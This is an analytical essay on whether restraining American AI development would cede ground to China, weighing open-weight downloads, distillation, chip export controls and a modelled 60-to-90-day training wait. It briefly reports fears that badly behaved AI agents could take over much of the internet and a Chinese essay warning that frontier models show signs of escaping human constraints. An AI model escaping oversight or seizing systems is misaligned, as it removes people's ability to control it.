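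The harms also spread differently, because an AI system can attack computers in other countries. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. The argument that a rival will build the technology anyway was weak against local bans on face searches, but it is stronger here because American restraint alone would not protect Americans from a dangerous system built in China.

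The same fact gives restraint a benefit it lacked in facial recognition. The leading country is the most likely to have the first serious accident, and its own citizens would suffer from it. That risk would also give China reason to welcome an American slowdown, and the United States reason to welcome a Chinese one. Beijing had no comparable interest in whether San Francisco's police used facial recognition, so there was nothing to negotiate.

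### Ground lost with few limits at home

Chinese developers have gained most visibly with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% in the year to August 2025 and American developers for just under 16%. OpenRouter, a service that routes programmers' requests to many different models, reported with the investment firm a16z that Chinese open models handled about 1% of its weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. This overstates Chinese models' share of AI use overall, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to try different models.

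No federal law limited what American companies could train or release in those years, and the federal government was repealing the few rules it had, so legal restraint cannot have caused the Chinese gains. The leading American companies may have caused them by not releasing the weights of their best models. They withheld the weights largely to charge for access and partly for fear of misuse. Withholding them for fear of misuse is a form of restraint, so the race argument is right here to a limited extent. The White House thought open-weight models had "geostrategic value" and wanted more American ones, which companies could have released without the repeal of any state law.

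Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had about half the market in Belarus and Cuba, where American services face restrictions. As with armed drones, buyers turned to China when American firms could not sell to them. Repealing domestic rules would not bring those customers back, because it would not lift sanctions or reverse companies' decisions to leave a country.

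Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the other main explanation for China's progress. In July 2026 Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Later that summer the company called for a crackdown on the practice and denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models (Willison). In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

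Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had a reason to play down Chinese skill, and the other two may have had a reason to defend it.

If the official is right, the race argument has a problem, because a country that progresses mainly by copying American models would slow down when American progress did. Anyone who says China depends on American models and would also overtake the United States during a short American pause needs to explain where the extra progress would come from. Distillation also requires access to the model being copied, so the United States lost ground to it by selling access widely, which is closer to too little restraint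 than too much.

Chip export controls make the effect of domestic restraint hard to isolate, as the exclusion of Hikvision did in the camera makers' accounts. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules since. If the American lead survives a future speed limit, the chip controls may be the reason, and if it shrinks, chips may have got past the controls. Because the controls target China, their success or failure is not evidence about domestic restraint.

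Sacks's own estimates show how hard it is to tell whether a policy has affected the US lead. He put the lead at three to six months in June 2025 and at six to nine months a year later. His supporters could credit a year of light regulation for the increase, and Anthropic could credit the chip controls, but a month later Anthropic warned that the gap was closing fast. There is no agreed way to measure the gap, and both Sacks and Anthropic were using an estimate to argue for a policy.

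In June 2026, government restraint made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. These were probably Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which Washington placed under export controls until the company added safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, but a large model takes months to prepare, so the shutdown cannot explain its quality. The shutdown may have done harm in another way. A foreign company that lost its AI service for 18 days has good reason to prefer a model it can download and run on its own computers, and the best of those are Chinese.

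The race argument usually treats the rival's speed as fixed, but China's may not be. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on that risk in such an authoritative outlet.

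So far these are only statements. China's facial recognition rules exempted research and training, and a Chinese AI law could likewise exempt the laboratories that matter most. Still, the statements came when the United States had no binding limits on how fast companies may build frontier AI, which is some evidence against the view that China would regulate only after America had. Amodei also welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, a small form of cooperation that does not require either to trust the other.

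### What a wait would cost

Sacks's estimate of the lead and Amodei's proposed wait are both in units of time, so it is possible to set one against the other. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and a law delays its developers by w months. Some fraction c of that delay also reaches the rival, because the rival learns from American models and has less to learn from while they stand still. Then

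new lead = L − (1 − c) × w

If the rival depends on nobody, c is 0 and the lead shrinks by the full delay. If it advances only by copying, c is 1 and the lead does not change. The table shows the worst case, a six-month lead and a 90-day wait, and the best case, a nine-month lead and a 60-day wait, counting 30 days as a month.

| | Lead of 6 months, wait of 90 days | Lead of 9 months, wait of 60 days |
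| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead after one wait, if the rival copies nothing | 3 months | 7 months |
| Lead after one wait, if half the delay reaches the rival | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| Lead after one wait, if the rival only copies | 6 months | 9 months |
| Waits that use up the lead, if the rival copies nothing | 2 | 5 |
| Waits that use up the lead, if half the delay reaches the rival | 4 | 9 |
| Waits that use up the lead, if the rival only copies | Never | Never |

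One wait would leave the United States ahead in every case, but the rule would apply to each new generation of models. If the rival copied nothing, the lead would be gone after the second wait in the worst case and during the fifth in the best case.

The actual loss should be smaller, because developers could still do research with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research one and a half times as fast. In 90 days at the old speed, a company does what it would have done in 60 days at the new speed, so it loses 30 days. At that rate, a six-month lead would last for six waits instead of two. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the company loses 81 of the 90 days. The loss is small when AI contributes little to AI research, but it approaches the full length of the wait when AI does most of that research, which is the situation the rule is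 meant for.

A waiting period would also work badly if it applied only to the developer. If the company sold its new model during those 60 to 90 days, a customer could use it for AI research before the company did. If that customer were a Chinese laboratory working through an intermediary, the rule would give it a head start, so a sensible law would have to cover customers too.

The larger difficulty is that Amodei wants a delay longer than the American lead of six to nine months. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. To delay by a year without falling behind, the United States would need its rival to slow by at least three months if the lead is nine months, and by six if the lead is six. That might happen if the rival depends on copying American models, or through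 chip controls or an agreement with Beijing. Amodei calls for chip controls and an agreement in his essays, so his plan is consistent, but it depends on them. He claims that pacing can preserve the American lead only if it is coordinated.

These calculations rest on a politician's guess about the lead, and a single number can't fully describe that lead. A country can be nine months ahead in the best laboratory model and level with its rivals in the models that most foreign customers use. The calculations are more useful for showing which facts the dispute depends on than for predicting a date.

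### When the argument would be right

The race argument would apply to a law that held American developers back by a year or more while Chinese developers, under no comparable limit, trained models on their own chips without copying. Even then, it would have to assume that a lead of a few months brings an advantage that a follower cannot later obtain. Otherwise, the United States would only lose some customers for a while.

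Some signs of this would be visible in advance. A Chinese model that does something no American model can do cannot have learned it by distillation, so several such models would show that c is closer to 0. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips at a similar cost to an American one would show the same. If Beijing passes its AI law, the exemptions will show whether the law covers the leading laboratories. If those laboratories have to accept outside testing before training a stronger model, an American wait of 60 to 90 days would cede much less ground than the table implies.

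The argument would also hold, more narrowly, if Congress let an agency block training without a deadline for its decisions. The length of a 90-day wait is known in advance, but an open-ended review could last as long as officials liked, and foreign customers would have to plan for that. Parekh reports that Amodei asked for a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Automatic release at the deadline would address the objection about delay, but it would also let a short-staffed agency clear a dangerous model by doing nothing.
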